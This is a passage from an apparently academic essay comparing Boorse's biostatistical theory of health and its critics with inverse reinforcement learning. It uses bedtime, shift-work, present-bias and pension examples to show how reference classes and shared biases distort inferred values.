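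Hausman replies on Boorse's behalf that statistics have a smaller role than Schwartz supposes. He reads Boorse as using the median only to identify an adequate level of functioning. Whether a heart is diseased then depends on how far below the median it pumps, not on how many other hearts pump as badly. In the table, the median stays at 60 whether 1 percent or 30 percent of the men have failing hearts, so a heart at 20 percent is equally far below it in both cases. This standard also counts the healthy 20-year-olds as healthy, since none of them is far from their median. In support, Hausman cites Boorse's later papers, which describe normal efficiency as a level "not far below" the mean of the reference class.

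This reading requires a measure of efficiency that doesn't come from statistics. On Hausman's definition, one set of capacities in a part is more efficient than another, relative to a goal of some system in the body, if it makes that system more likely to reach the goal, given a relevant environment and other parts that work adequately. Suppose Jack's thyroid is overactive and Jill's is underactive. Statistics can show how unusual their hormone levels are, but we need to know what the hormones do to say whose gland works worse, or even to draw the curve on which the two glands would appear. The answer may also depend on the goal, because the best hormone level for building proteins may not be the best for using energy.

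Once physiologists can make these comparisons, Hausman thinks, it matters much less where anyone sets the boundary between healthy and unhealthy. If George can walk two blocks before the pain in his hip stops him and Peter can walk for miles, then Peter's hip is healthier, whether or not we call George's unhealthy. Hausman adapts this emphasis on comparison from Schroeder, who suspects in *Rethinking Health* that the correct theory of health is comparative. But a yes-or-no answer still has practical uses, such as deciding who qualifies for disability payments.

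Hausman's reading still requires someone to decide how much worse than the median is too much. And in the last row of the table, the median itself has fallen to 20, so the failing hearts have become the standard of adequacy. Hausman avoids that result by departing from Boorse. He holds that a level of functioning that seriously threatens the body's goals is pathological however common it is, provided that better levels are not extremely rare. The 60 percent would then be ill, but their illness would no longer depend on what is typical.

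Schramme (2021), in *The Quantitative Problem for Theories of Dysfunction and Disease*, goes further in the same direction. He sets the threshold by what a part has to deliver for the functions that depend on it. Mr Smith's heart counts as pumping too little because his lungs cannot work properly with fluid in them. This explains more than saying that his heart pumps less than most men's, and it would still hold if most men had the same trouble. It leaves part of the problem unsolved, since how well the lungs must work depends in turn on what the rest of the body needs. Schramme also argues that medicine should count as diseases only those dysfunctions that matter clinically, and he allows human interests to influence which ones do.

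### A disease need not be bad

Boorse claims that we can tell whether a condition is a disease without making a value judgment. Cowpox is a disease, but it protects against smallpox and so could save your life during an epidemic. Short sight is a disease, but a conscript might be glad of it if it kept him out of the infantry. Conversely, it would be very useful to regrow a severed limb or smell carbon monoxide, but people who cannot are healthy, because no typical human can.

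In *On the Distinction between Disease and Illness*, Boorse (1975) compares health to the mechanical condition of a 1965 Volkswagen. The car is in perfect condition when it matches its designer's specifications, whether or not the design was any good. A high-performance carburettor may make the car better without improving its condition. For an organism, the species design takes the place of the specifications. The comparison explains why a mutant with a sixth sense would be no healthier than the rest of us. It is less useful for setting the cut-off, for the reason Schwartz's printers illustrate.

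Doctors make value judgments, and Boorse accounts for these by distinguishing two senses of health. Theoretical health is the absence of disease. Practical health is roughly the absence of illness. An illness is a disease serious enough to incapacitate someone, and it is therefore undesirable for them, entitles them to special treatment and excuses behaviour that others would normally criticise. Athlete's foot is a disease but not an illness. Laboratory fruit flies can be diseased, but we don't call them ill. The two senses can give very different numbers. Boorse cites pathology textbooks that define emphysema by a type of lung damage, which he takes to be present in up to half of all people, mostly without symptoms. An American survey counted only people who had been told by a health professional that they had emphysema, and found 18 in every 1,000.

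In both senses, a diagnosis leaves open what anyone should do. Boorse argues that health is worth having because of what it lets people do, and calls biological normality "an instrumental rather than an intrinsic good". The argument is easy to make for most organs. Nearly everyone wants to survive, and a heart that pumps is useful for almost anything else a person might want.

The cut-off between normal and abnormal function is the weakest point in Boorse's claim to be value-free. In a footnote, he considers the suggestion that people set it more strictly for the functions they care about more. He concedes that, if they do, even the theoretical concept of disease might depend on values "in this minimal way". But he thinks one could equally say that doctors sometimes have good reasons to treat a normal condition. That reply defends the concept, but it doesn't provide a way to set the cut-off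 without consulting values.

Boorse makes a much larger concession about improvement. Treatment for people below the species norm always moves them towards it, but improvements above the norm can go in different directions, because nobody can become both the best sprinter and the best weightlifter that their body allows. Someone has to decide which excellences are worth having. Ideals of health beyond the absence of disease are therefore, in his words, "not discoverable, but only advocable".

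### How the theory corresponds to inverse reinforcement learning

Most parts of Boorse's theory have a counterpart in IRL:

| | Biostatistical theory | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the evidence | members of a reference class | the demonstrators |
| What one observes | what the parts of the body do | what people choose |
| The goals | survival and reproduction, fixed in advance | a reward function, inferred |
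| What links observation to goals | knowledge of causes in the body | a model of how rationally people choose |
| What one reads off | functions and adequate levels | the goals |
| Falling short | disease | choosing the option with lower reward |
| What the evidence leaves open | the cut-off | the rationality parameter β |

Boorse and the IRL learner both treat typical facts as important only when they relate to a goal. Every beating heart makes a noise, but Boorse does not count the noise as a function of the heart because it does nothing for survival. Similarly, the IRL learner does not infer that the commuter of the previous section values traffic, even though she spends most of her journey in it, because a reward at the office explains her turns much better.

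The main difference is that Boorse fixes the goals and uses observation to discover what the parts are for and how well they usually work, while an IRL learner fixes a model of rationality and uses observation to discover the goals. Because Boorse's goal doesn't depend on how many hearts reach it, he can rank the runner's rare heart above the common one. A learner that has only the 62–38 split cannot rank going to bed above the more common choice in the same way. Hausman remarks that one must know which thyroid levels work better before asking how common they are, and this learner lacks that kind of information. If somebody supplied a goal, such as being rested at seven the next morning, going to bed might be the better choice for most of the 62.

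When IRL learns from many situations, it can infer that most people chose wrongly in one of them, as it could with the taxi drivers at a single junction, but only from what the same people do elsewhere. Boorse's standard for the heart, by contrast, isn't an average of what other organs do.

Boorse's goals still depend partly on behaviour. Biologists recognise that an organism is directed towards survival partly by watching it adjust to obstacles, much as a learner infers the commuter's destination from her turns. They face a similar ambiguity, because the behaviour fits several goals at once. Boorse resolves it by looking at which goals physiologists already use, but a value learner has no equivalent body of knowledge about the goals behind how people spend their evenings.

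Moving the cut-off changes which hearts count as diseased but never which of two hearts pumps better. Similarly, changing β in a one-step choice never reverses the ranking of A and B. Agreeing on a cut-off or a value for β would therefore not correct any error in either ranking.

Boorse describes a condition and leaves open whether anyone should change it, whereas a value learner infers a reward function so that a system can act on it. Ambitious value learning aims at improvement, and Boorse thinks that facts about the species don't determine which direction improvement should take. His argument that normal organs are worth having is also hard to apply to value learning, because it relies on a sound heart being useful whatever its owner wants, and a value learner has to infer what the person wants. Boorse saw this difficulty when he turned from bodies to minds. He wrote that if a person's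 desires differ from those typical of the species, it is not obvious why that person should want typical ones, unless having them would make life go better.

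## Typical for whom, and in what circumstances?

Boorse judges whether a man's heart is healthy by comparing it with the hearts of other men of about the same age. Kingma argued in 2007 that Boorse had no factual basis for choosing this comparison group, or reference class, over others. The objection may also apply to value learning, because anyone who pools data on how 100 people spend their evenings to infer what they value has chosen a reference class.

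Kingma accepts that the theory needs such groups. Doctors generally consider a woman diseased if her testosterone is at the normal level for men, and statistics for the whole species could not explain why. But if heavy drinkers counted as a group, their damaged livers would be healthy on Boorse's definition, because such livers are typical of heavy drinkers. Boorse can't exclude the group because its members' livers are diseased, since disease is what his theory is meant to define. He needs some other reason, which has to be factual if the theory is to be free of values.

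### Natural, uniform and designed

Boorse says that a proper reference class is natural and has a uniform functional design. Kingma tests each of these words.

If a class is natural because it occurs in nature, people with diabetes form a natural class too. If it is natural because it is common, short-sighted people qualify and queen bees, which are very rare, do not, though we surely ought to compare a queen with other queens. If it has to be a natural kind, a grouping that exists in the world however people classify things, Kingma can't see how men would qualify and people with Down's syndrome would not, since in both cases a genetic difference produces the visible features by which we recognise the group.

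Uniformity within a group doesn't make it the right reference group either. In Kingma's example, an anatomical atlas shows how closely women resemble one another, but an atlas of pathology shows that people who share a disease also resemble one another, which is how doctors can diagnose them.

If "design" means what is written in the genes, it includes Huntington's disease. If it means what people are born with, it excludes age groups, since age changes after birth. An evolutionary definition handles some cases better, because natural selection maintains the two sexes and doesn't maintain heart defects. But selection also maintains sickle-cell anaemia, and Boorse had already said that evolution is irrelevant to function and health. Even in combination, the three words don't exclude Down's syndrome, which occurs in nature, is easy to recognise and is genetic.

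Kingma then imagines a rival theory, called XST, that is the same as Boorse's except that it also divides people by sexual orientation. Boorse's theory counts homosexuality as a disease because it interferes with reproduction as that typically works among men in general. Boorse accepts this result, but has argued repeatedly that it doesn't make homosexuality bad or mean that anyone should treat it. XST compares gay men with other gay men, so it doesn't count homosexuality as a disease. There is no fact about men's bodies on which the two theories differ. Kingma concludes that Boorse's theory can't tell us whether homosexuality is a disease, because anyone who prefers it to XST has already answered the question. She allows that the theory may be free of values once someone has fixed the classes, but fixing them is an evaluative choice that may reflect ideas about normal sexual attraction.

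### Can Boorse defend his choice?

Kingma offers a reply on Boorse's behalf, adapted from Boorse's defence of survival and reproduction as the body's goals. Choosing to build a house of wood instead of concrete is a value judgment, but that doesn't make the concept of wood evaluative. Doctors could likewise have studied something other than health, and health would still be a factual matter. Kingma accepts this, but it doesn't help a person who wants to know whether a contested condition is a disease, because each theory gives a factual answer and the answers conflict.

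Boorse's own reply, in 2014, relied on an analogy with the word "mare", according to Werkhoven's *Health and Reference Classes* (2020). If somebody defined a mare as an adult female mammal, a sow would be a mare. We can reject that definition by looking at how people use the word, without consulting our values, and Boorse thinks we can settle on his theory in the same way, by looking at medical usage. Werkhoven is sympathetic but unconvinced, because a critic can say that medical usage merely records what doctors valued at the time. The critic could point to homosexuality, which the American Psychiatric Association removed from its manual of mental disorders in 1973, so an appeal to usage gives one answer before that date and another after it.

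Wiśniewski (2012), in *A note on being healthy*, proposes a factual test instead. People who share a feature may form a reference class only if the feature doesn't lower their prospects of survival or reproduction below what is typical of the species. Heavy drinkers and diabetics fail this test, and he thinks the sexes and age groups pass. Kingma (2012), in a reply under the same title, points out that men fail it, since they die at higher rates than women at every age. If the test allowed small reductions, people with colds could form a class. Newborns are also a problem, because their mortality is high and they can't reproduce.

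Wiśniewski tried to defend the use of age groups by saying that the passage of time doesn't itself cause weakness. Kingma answers that if only causes matter, the excluded groups can be readmitted under other descriptions. Sugar in the urine is a sign of diabetes but doesn't cause its symptoms, so "people with sugar in their urine" would be an acceptable class, and their typical blood sugar would count as healthy for them.

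Werkhoven defends Boorse differently. He thinks the charge of circularity rests on too strict a standard. Philosophers who work on causation test their theories against clear cases of cause and effect, and nobody calls that circular. Boorse can likewise use clear cases of disease to choose his reference classes, provided that the definition itself doesn't mention disease. The clear cases also aren't simply the conditions that people dislike. Boorse's examples are shortness, which people may dislike although it isn't a disease, and cowpox, a disease that people may want because it protects against smallpox.

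Werkhoven proposes that, in disputed cases, a condition can't define a reference class if it makes sense to ask whether that condition is a disease, because answering the question requires comparing people who have the condition with people who don't. This rules out reference classes based on short sight or sexual orientation. Species and sex are still allowed, because it is odd to ask whether being a parrot or being female is a disease.

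His point about circularity seems right, since a definition has to be checked against something. The rule for disputed cases is less secure, because it depends on which questions people find sensible. Werkhoven admits it isn't so odd to ask whether being old is unhealthy, though he thinks we normally ask whether someone is healthy for their age. Some doctors argue that ageing is a disease. If it makes sense to ask whether being old is unhealthy, the rule removes age from Boorse's classes, and we would have to compare Mr Smith's 70-year-old heart with the hearts of 20-year-old men.

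### Whose bones should doctors compare?

Boorse has dismissed the problem, writing that rival concepts of disease "exist only in the minds of philosophers". Binney (2022) checked this against medical practice in *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture*. Osteoporosis weakens bones so that they break easily. In 1994 the World Health Organization (WHO) defined it as a bone density at least 2.5 standard deviations below the average for young adults. Since 2007 the WHO has used white American women in their twenties as the reference group for both older women and men of 50 and over. This conflicts with Boorse's criteria, which compare people with others of their own age group and sex.

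Doctors chose this group because they wanted to predict fractures. Men and women with the same measured density have about the same risk of breaking a bone, but men start with more bone. Suppose young women average 90 on some scale and young men average 100, with a standard deviation of 10 in both sexes. An old woman and an old man both measure 70. Compared with young people of their own sex, she is 2 standard deviations below average and he is 3, so only he would be diagnosed with osteoporosis, although their bones are equally likely to break. Binney attributes the choice of a single comparison group partly to the ethical intuition that people at equal risk should get the same diagnosis.

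Boorse has a possible answer to part of this. Old age may not be a proper stage of the human design, in which case young adults are the biologically correct comparison for the old. He recognises that this would make the menopause pathological, which medicine doesn't seem ready to accept. His answer also wouldn't explain why doctors compare old men with young women.

Binney (2024), in *Reference-Class Problems Are Real*, found that physicians who diagnose low bone density in children adjust for puberty, body size, muscle mass and bone age (a measure of how mature the skeleton is), as well as age and sex. A small girl of 12 who has not reached puberty might have a low density for her age but an ordinary one for her stage of growth. Binney argues that physicians calibrate the groups they compare children with using what they already know about which children are healthy, and that they also choose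 these groups for practical reasons such as predicting fractures.

The choice of comparison group affects which children are flagged as having low bone mass. *Impact of outer width of the metacarpal diaphysis on the identification of low bone mass in children* examined hand X-rays of eight-year-olds. In comparisons with all children of the same sex, most of those with low bone mass had narrow bones. In comparisons only with children whose bones were about as wide, the low results were spread more evenly across bone widths. A narrow-boned child could therefore count as low in the first comparison but not in the second.

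Binney offers strong evidence against the claim that doctors never choose between classes, but weaker evidence that their choices are only a matter of values, since the chance that a bone will break is a fact. A defender of Boorse could also say that estimating fracture risk is prevention, and that a risk of harm is not itself a disease. Binney replies that a doctor who looks for weak bones before they break is trying to prevent the same suffering as one who estimates risk, so it would be arbitrary to rely only on the first to learn what a disease is.

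### The poisoned digestive system

Even with an agreed group, we have to say in which circumstances to make the comparison. In *Pathology as Reduced Efficiency*, Thorell (2021) sets out an argument that Kingma published in 2010. Carol's digestive system works at full capacity when she rests after a meal and is almost idle when she fasts or exercises. Both are typical and healthy, so a theory of health has to be based on what is typical in a given situation. Now suppose Carol swallows a poison that paralyses her digestive system, so that it is almost idle again. That is also typical of a digestive system in that situation, but she is plainly not well.

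So Boorse must either ignore the situation and call Carol's digestion defective whenever she fasts, or take account of it and call her digestion healthy when she has been poisoned. The same problem arises in other cases, since liver failure is the typical response to a paracetamol overdose and broken bones are the typical response to violence.

Hausman replied in 2011 that Kingma had confused whether it is normal to lose an ability in some situation with whether it is normal to lack that ability. Nearly everyone who took the poison would lose the ability to digest a meal, but most people have that ability and Carol now lacks it. On this view, one compares what an organ is disposed to do across many situations, not only what it is doing at the moment.

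Kingma objects that this would make pregnancy a collection of diseases. Compared with women in general, pregnant women are less able to run and lift, can't hold as much urine and have partly suppressed immune systems. Thorell answers that a woman who isn't pregnant has the same dispositions, because she would have the same difficulties if she were. Thorell represents a disposition as a table that lists how a part would perform in every possible situation, including conditions inside the body such as the presence of a fetus and hormone levels.

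But poison in the gut is also a fact inside the body, and anyone who had swallowed it would have an idle gut. Thorell holds that the poison has altered the table itself, whereas pregnancy only determines which row applies. That is plausible for a poison that does lasting damage. If the gut stops only while the poison is present, it is hard to tell whether the table has changed or a different row applies without relying on our knowledge that pregnancy is healthy and poisoning isn't. Kingma's problem about groups then returns, since someone has to decide whether being pregnant, or being poisoned, is a legitimate basis for comparison.

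Garson and Piccinini (2011), in *Functions and their Appropriate Rate of Performance*, offer a way to choose the situations without asking what organs usually do in them. They count a situation as appropriate for a function if it is typical and performing the function in it contributes to survival or reproduction. An organ is dysfunctional if it can't perform at an adequate rate in such a situation. Digesting lunch helps Carol survive, so her gut should be able to work after lunch, but a paralysed gut can't. While she is fasting there is nothing to digest, so an idle gut is no defect. This handles Carol's case well, but only because we know what digestion is for.

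Hausman later added a standard for whole environments. In a place without vitamin C, scurvy is typical, and comparing people there only with one another would count it as healthy. He therefore compares their abilities with those of people in a benchmark environment. The benchmark must be widespread, long-lasting and stable, and the species must have sustained its population in it. It must also give the organ something to do, which rules out total darkness for testing eyes. Hausman uses this benchmark only to decide whether an organ is healthy. To judge which of two organs works better, he uses the environment that people actually live in. Where fast food is everywhere, a person with a mildly overactive thyroid may be healthier overall than a person with a normal one.

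### Two groups on the sofa

Suppose that the learner now finds out who has to get up early. Of the 100 viewers, 60 have the next day free and 40 must rise early. With β = 1, their choices give the following reward differences:

| Viewers | Watch another episode (A) | Go to bed (B) | R(A) − R(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 with the next day free | 54 | 6 | +2.20 |
| 40 who must rise early | 8 | 32 | −1.39 |
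| All 100 | 62 | 38 | +0.49 |

The pooled figure has the wrong sign for the early risers and greatly understates the preference of the others. It also differs from the average of the two groups' figures weighted by size, which is 0.76. A streaming service that relied on the pooled figure would start the next episode for everybody, which would match 62 of their choices. Starting it only for people with a free day ahead would match 86.

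The pooled result also depends on who else is in the pool. Giroux (2015), in *Epidemiology and the bio-statistical theory of disease*, recounts an objection to Boorse from the philosopher J. David Guerrero. George has an average heart. If everyone else became as fit as the cyclist Lance Armstrong, George would count as diseased on Boorse's theory, although nothing in his body had changed. The learner has the same problem. If 40 viewers had the next day free and 60 had to rise early, and each group behaved as before, 48 would watch and 52 would go to bed. The inferred difference would fall from 0.49 to −0.08, so the learner would rank going to bed first.

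Letting the data choose the groups could produce the kind of group that worried Kingma. A rule that divides people wherever this makes their choices easier to predict would accept the split by early starts, but knowing who drinks heavily also makes it easier to predict the state of people's livers. Suppose the eight early risers who watched are compulsive viewers who have been trying to cut down. Their choice is at least unusual among the 40, but if the rule puts them in a group of their own, everyone in that group chose A, and the learner infers as strong a preference for A as the model allows.

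Werkhoven's rule would help a little here. To test whether compulsion distorts people's choices, we would compare people with and without it instead of giving compulsive viewers a separate pool. But without a known goal, such as doctors have for an organ, the comparison shows only that the two groups choose differently. Early starts and compulsion both change what people do at eleven o'clock. We regard an early start as a reason to go to bed and compulsion as an interference with choice, but we can't learn that distinction from the shares of A and B.

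So the designer has to decide whose behaviour to count and in which circumstances, usually by choosing what the system records. As with bone density, the choice depends on what the result is for. A company can safely pool everyone's data to forecast total traffic on similar nights, but a system meant to help a particular viewer can't.

### Is it the person or the situation?

The two groups may not disagree about values at all. If an IRL learner includes the next morning in its description of the state, a single reward function fits everyone. In that function, the extra episode is worth 2.20 more than going to bed, but the sleep lost by watching it before an early start subtracts about 3.6. The early risers would watch if they had the next day free, and the others would mostly go to bed if they had to get up early.

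The data fit another explanation equally well. Perhaps the early risers care less for television, and people like them tend to take jobs that start early. If so, they would go to bed at eleven on holiday too. A record in which each person appears on only one kind of night can't distinguish the two explanations, but observing the same people before working days and days off would help.

A policy gives a person's action in every state, much like Thorell's table of what an organ would do in every situation. IRL therefore already incorporates Hausman's advice to look at dispositions instead of single performances. The difficulty about poison also applies to IRL. Suppose a man watches television until two in the morning whenever he has been drinking. The same behaviour can lead the learner to different conclusions, depending on how the designer describes it. If the designer makes being drunk part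 of the state, the learner concludes that he values late television when drunk. If the designer treats drink as something that impairs his choices, the learner can discount those nights.

Garson and Piccinini's proposal doesn't transfer to value learning, because a learner using it would need a correct description of a viewer's goals before it could identify the evenings when her choice is a good guide to them.

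### Could the learner model each person separately?

A system could avoid the need for pools by learning a separate reward function for each user, which partly answers the objection. This approach would be absurd in medicine, because a liver compared only with itself is always typical, so nobody would ever count as ill. But people can differ in what they value without anything having gone wrong. If someone loves watching films at dawn, a system that serves her should learn that unusual taste instead of correcting it towards the average.

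The method needs far more data than a single night. After one choice, each viewer has picked the same option every time, so the inferred preference is infinite. If the teacher watches another episode on 20 of 30 school nights, the best estimate of her reward difference is 0.69, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 1.44, which includes zero, so she might still be indifferent.

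Designers can compensate by starting from a group's figure and adjusting it as evidence about the individual arrives, but then the choice of group matters again. Suppose the system gives the group's share the same weight as ten nights of personal evidence, and a new user goes to bed on each of her first three nights. Its estimate is still +0.81 in favour of the next episode if it started her in the group with free mornings, but −1.70 if it started her with the early risers. The same three nights lead to opposite recommendations, and the difference would take many more nights to wear off.

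Even with unlimited data, the learner would have to decide which of the teacher's evenings to pool. School nights and holidays might give different answers, as might evenings with her husband and evenings alone. Within each set, a learner using the noisy-choice formula infers that she prefers whatever she does more often. If she stays up most school nights and regrets it every morning, a model fitted only to her data will attribute the late nights to her values more confidently than a pooled model would, because the pooled data include colleagues who went to bed. Individual models keep the majority's tastes from overriding one person's, but the learner can still mistake that person's habits for what she thinks best.

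### Habits formed under hardship

Suppose a hospital cleaner has started work at five in the morning for 20 years and is in bed by nine. A learner that ignores her shifts would infer that she has no interest in evening television, evening classes or seeing friends who work ordinary hours. Including the shifts in the state mostly corrects this error, because the learner can then infer that she gives up her evenings to keep her job.

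Her behaviour after she retires is harder to interpret. She could now stay up, but she still goes to bed at nine and says that she never cared for late nights. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when people have adjusted it to fit what was available to them. Perhaps hers is adaptive, and with other work she would have come to enjoy long evenings. Or perhaps she discovered while working early shifts that she loves quiet mornings. Her choices are the same in both cases, even now that the constraint that shaped them is gone.

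Hausman's benchmark gives the wrong result if we use it to count only habits that a person would also have formed in suitable surroundings. It works for vitamin C because deficiency stops the body from doing things we know it needs to do. But for habits, his criteria would accept hard labour and poverty as suitable surroundings, since both have been widespread, long-lasting and stable, and human populations have sustained themselves under both. To exclude them, the designer would need a standard of fair or decent conditions, which is a moral standard and not a fact about what is common.

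It would also be a mistake to discard every habit shaped by hardship. That would give a system grounds to overrule poor people more often than rich ones, and to tell the cleaner that her love of the early morning isn't really hers. Hausman's distinction between actual and benchmark environments is more useful. While she works the early shift, a system that helps her tonight should let her sleep, whatever she would want in a better job. If the same system were advising on whether to change the hospital's shifts, it shouldn't treat her early nights as evidence that she is content with her hours. It could ask her, or the hospital could let her try a later shift for a few months. Her choices after the trial would be better evidence, because she would have tried both shifts.

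## What if nearly everyone has the same defect or makes the same mistake?

Sorting people into better groups doesn't help when every group has the same fault. Boorse cites medical references that say most people have fatty streaks in their main arteries by age 20, and that class even the early stages of this process as a disease, atherosclerosis. It runs for decades without symptoms, and its first sign is often a fatal heart attack. Yet if nearly every man of 50 has it, clogged arteries are typical for that group, and Boorse's definition counts an artery as healthy if it works as well as is typical. A value learner has the same problem if nearly everyone who stays up late is making a mistake.

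### The second anomaly

Boorse recognised this problem in 1977 and listed it as one of two anomalies in his theory of health. His examples of universal or near-universal diseases were tooth decay, lung irritation, atherosclerosis and enlarged prostates in old men.

The definition can still classify a defect as disease when everyone has it, because it requires each part of the body to work as that part typically does. Suppose that every adult has 28 teeth and that three of them, in random places, are decayed. Everyone has tooth decay, but any particular tooth is sound in about 89 percent of adults. A decayed left molar is therefore worse than left molars typically are, so it counts as diseased. The definition fails only when everyone has the same damage in the same place, as when polluted air irritates everyone's lungs throughout.

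Boorse added a clause for those cases, under which a disease could also be "a limitation on functional ability caused by environmental agents", however common. He reasoned that a species design should describe the organism itself, so anyone working out that design should exclude damage caused by the organism's surroundings. By this definition, if soot has cut everyone's lung capacity by a tenth, everyone has a lung disease.

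This clause adds a standard that isn't statistical. In a survey, the sooty city's lungs would all look alike. To learn that a tenth of their function is missing, someone has to know how well the same lungs would work in clean air. That is a fact about causes, so the clause doesn't obviously introduce a value judgment.

The clause also needs a limit. Gravity restricts how high people can jump, but nobody thinks this makes the whole species diseased. Boorse appeals to the distinction biologists draw between internal and external causes, as when they say a trait is under genetic control. But soot and gravity are both external. To count soot but not gravity as a cause of disease, we have to specify the environment in which we are judging the organism. Hausman later used his benchmark environment for this purpose.

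Boorse's revised definition still has a problem with damage that comes from within. He accepted that, under this definition, no genetic disease can be universal. The definition also rules out treating the ordinary decline of old age as a disease when its causes are internal, although some medical authors treat it as one. Boorse admitted in 1977 that he had no solution.

It is unclear how much Boorse still relies on the clause. A 1997 statement of the theory, which Schwartz quotes, includes it, but Boorse's brief summaries in 2022 and 2024 mention only function that is subnormal for the species, sex and age. In a note to the 2024 paper, he grants that, on his theory, it is hard to see how a condition that most people have can be a disease. He recalls an earlier suggestion that atherosclerosis is pathological only when excessive for the person's age. That suggestion makes the theory consistent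 again but contradicts the medical sources, which Boorse treats as the best authority on what counts as a disease.

What counts as "excessive for one's age" can also change over time. Giroux describes how chronic diseases replaced infections as the main cause of death in developed countries during the twentieth century. Some of these chronic diseases, including atherosclerosis, high blood pressure and osteoporosis, now affect more than a fifth of people in the older age groups. A man's diagnosis could change just because other people's arteries had changed, as in Guerrero's example of George's heart.

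In one case Boorse avoids a universal defect by changing what he measures. A healthy man's ejaculate contains roughly 300 million sperm, nearly all of which will never fertilise an egg, and according to a handbook he cites, a sample can be normal with almost a quarter of its sperm dead. If each cell had to be fit for its function, every man would have a disease. Boorse says a pathology built into the design of mammals is incompatible with his theory, so he treats the whole sample as the working unit. This is sensible, but choosing that unit depends on knowing how sperm compete and what the competition achieves, which he couldn't have learned by counting dead cells.

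Doctors often look at consequences instead. Boorse noted in 1977 that one textbook's upper limit for diastolic blood pressure (the lower of the two readings) might reflect higher rates of illness and death above it. Giroux reports that doctors now set the limit by how mortality rises with pressure, along with economic and therapeutic considerations. Such a limit can classify most of a population as having high blood pressure. Some philosophers define a body part's function as what natural selection favoured it for. They can also say that the part is failing in everyone, though their approach has its own difficulties.

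### Measuring only the healthy

As Boorse points out, the reference range on a laboratory report is the middle 95 percent of results from people who appear healthy, so someone has to judge who is healthy before the range can be calculated. Boorse had already remarked in 1977 that medical writers say their normal values describe the average healthy person, not the average person. He called this "unfortunate for the project of using statistical normality to analyze health".

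Reference ranges therefore don't prove that medicine gets its norms from statistics alone. This doesn't refute his theory, which doesn't use them.

Screening also misses any defect that the screeners can't see. Boorse acknowledges that some people in the sample will have hidden diseases. Nearly all of them will have atherosclerosis, which begins in childhood. Choosing apparently healthy people removes unusual defects from the sample, but not those that nearly everyone has.

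A person who takes 20 independent tests has a 64 percent chance of at least one result outside the 95 percent range. The physician Edmond Murphy thought it absurd to conclude that a normal person is "anyone who has not been sufficiently investigated". Boorse replies that the conclusion is true, since nearly everybody has at least a bruise or a mole. His theory allows for a population in which everyone has a different fault, but it has difficulty when they all have the same one.

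Designers of value learners screen people too. IRL systems often learn from experts, and calling someone an expert driver presupposes some idea of good driving. There are no recognised experts at deciding when to go to bed. A designer could train the system only on people who feel rested at seven in the morning, but she would then have decided for herself that being rested matters more than watching the episode. If those people share a bias, the system would still learn it.

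### Errors that don't average out

Pooling many people's choices works well against random error. Suppose that at eleven o'clock going to bed is the better choice for everyone, and that each person independently picks it 80 percent of the time. A majority of five people will be right about 94 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 almost always. If everyone instead has the same weakness and picks the worse option 80 percent of the time, those become the rates at which the majority is wrong.

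Present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now, is a plausible example of such a weakness. Suppose a good night's sleep is worth 10 to someone tomorrow, and watching the next episode is worth 6 tonight. Without the bias, they compare 10 with 6 and go to bed. If the bias halves the value of anything that comes tomorrow, they compare 5 with 6 and watch the episode.

Under the noisy-choice formula with β = 1, the two kinds of viewer behave like this:

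| | No present bias | Tomorrow counts half |
|---|---|---|
| How much better watching seems at the time | −4 | +1 |
| Share who watch | 2% | 73% |
| R(A) − R(B), inferred by a learner that ignores the bias | −4 | +1 |
| True R(A) − R(B) | −4 | −4 |

The learner is right about the first group. For the second, it infers that watching is better by 1, when watching is actually worse by 4. With more data, the estimate becomes more precise but stays wrong. The 95 percent confidence interval for the inferred difference is about 0.56 to 1.44 with 100 biased viewers and about 0.96 to 1.04 with 10,000. Finding people who choose more reliably doesn't help either, because at β = 2, 88 percent of the biased viewers would watch.

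Telling the learner about the bias is not enough by itself. Given that tomorrow counts half, Tuesday's choices show only that the episode is worth 1 more than half the value of sleep. The episode could be worth 6 and sleep 10, or the episode could be worth 1 and sleep 0, in which case watching would be the better choice.

Suppose the learner also sees choices that people make on Sunday, when Tuesday's episode and Wednesday's rest are both in the future. The bias then halves both values, so people compare 3 with 5, and 88 percent of them choose an early night. If the learner knows the size of the bias, it can use both sets of choices to work out that the values are 6 and 10. But it has to assume that the error is in Tuesday evening's choices. Somebody else might say that people are too strict with themselves on Sundays, and behaviour alone can't separate a bias from a value.

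Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, simulated a similar problem. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. A learner has to infer how much she values getting it done. One learner assumes that she acts optimally apart from random noise. An optimal person would do the work on the first day or never, so after six days of waiting this learner is very confident that the task isn't worth the effort to her. When she does it on the ninth day, the learner attributes all her behaviour to noise and returns to roughly its initial estimate. A second learner allows for the possibility that Alice is a hyperbolic discounter, someone who gives disproportionate weight to effort and rewards that are close in time. This learner never becomes confident that the task isn't worth the effort to her.

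Observing a whole class of students like Alice wouldn't correct the first learner's mistake. On the sixth day, the learner would have evidence from 30 people that students don't care about their essays.

Some failings that nearly everyone shares, such as forgetting passwords, are unrelated to time. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that a learner without a model of forgetting might infer that a person intends to keep resetting their passwords. A learner can also predict behaviour accurately while being wrong about what a person wants. If someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on the hundredth, a learner that models her as enjoying boring work will predict her behaviour correctly 99 percent of the time.

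### Pensions and Twitter

Those examples stipulate what people really value. Evidence about real people is harder to interpret, but there is a good deal of it.

Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that changed how employees joined its pension plan. New employees had to sign up until April 1998, when the company began enrolling them automatically unless they opted out. The economic terms of the plan stayed the same. Of those hired under the new rule, 86 percent were in the plan, compared with 49 percent of those hired in the year before the change, who had had longer to sign up. Many of the new employees also kept the contribution rate and fund the company had picked for them, a combination few earlier employees had chosen.

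A learner that used the noisy-choice formula with β = 1 and ignored the default would infer that the earlier employees valued joining 0.04 less than not joining, and that the later ones valued it 1.82 more. The typical choice depended on which option required no paperwork, since it is very unlikely that the company happened to start hiring people who cared so much more about retirement.

This shows that typical behaviour can change when values probably haven't, but not which behaviour people endorse. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2002), in *Defined Contribution Pensions*, come closer to answering that question by matching a survey of employees to their pension records. Out of every 100 employees, 68 said they were saving too little and 24 planned to raise their contributions within two months, but only three did so within four months.

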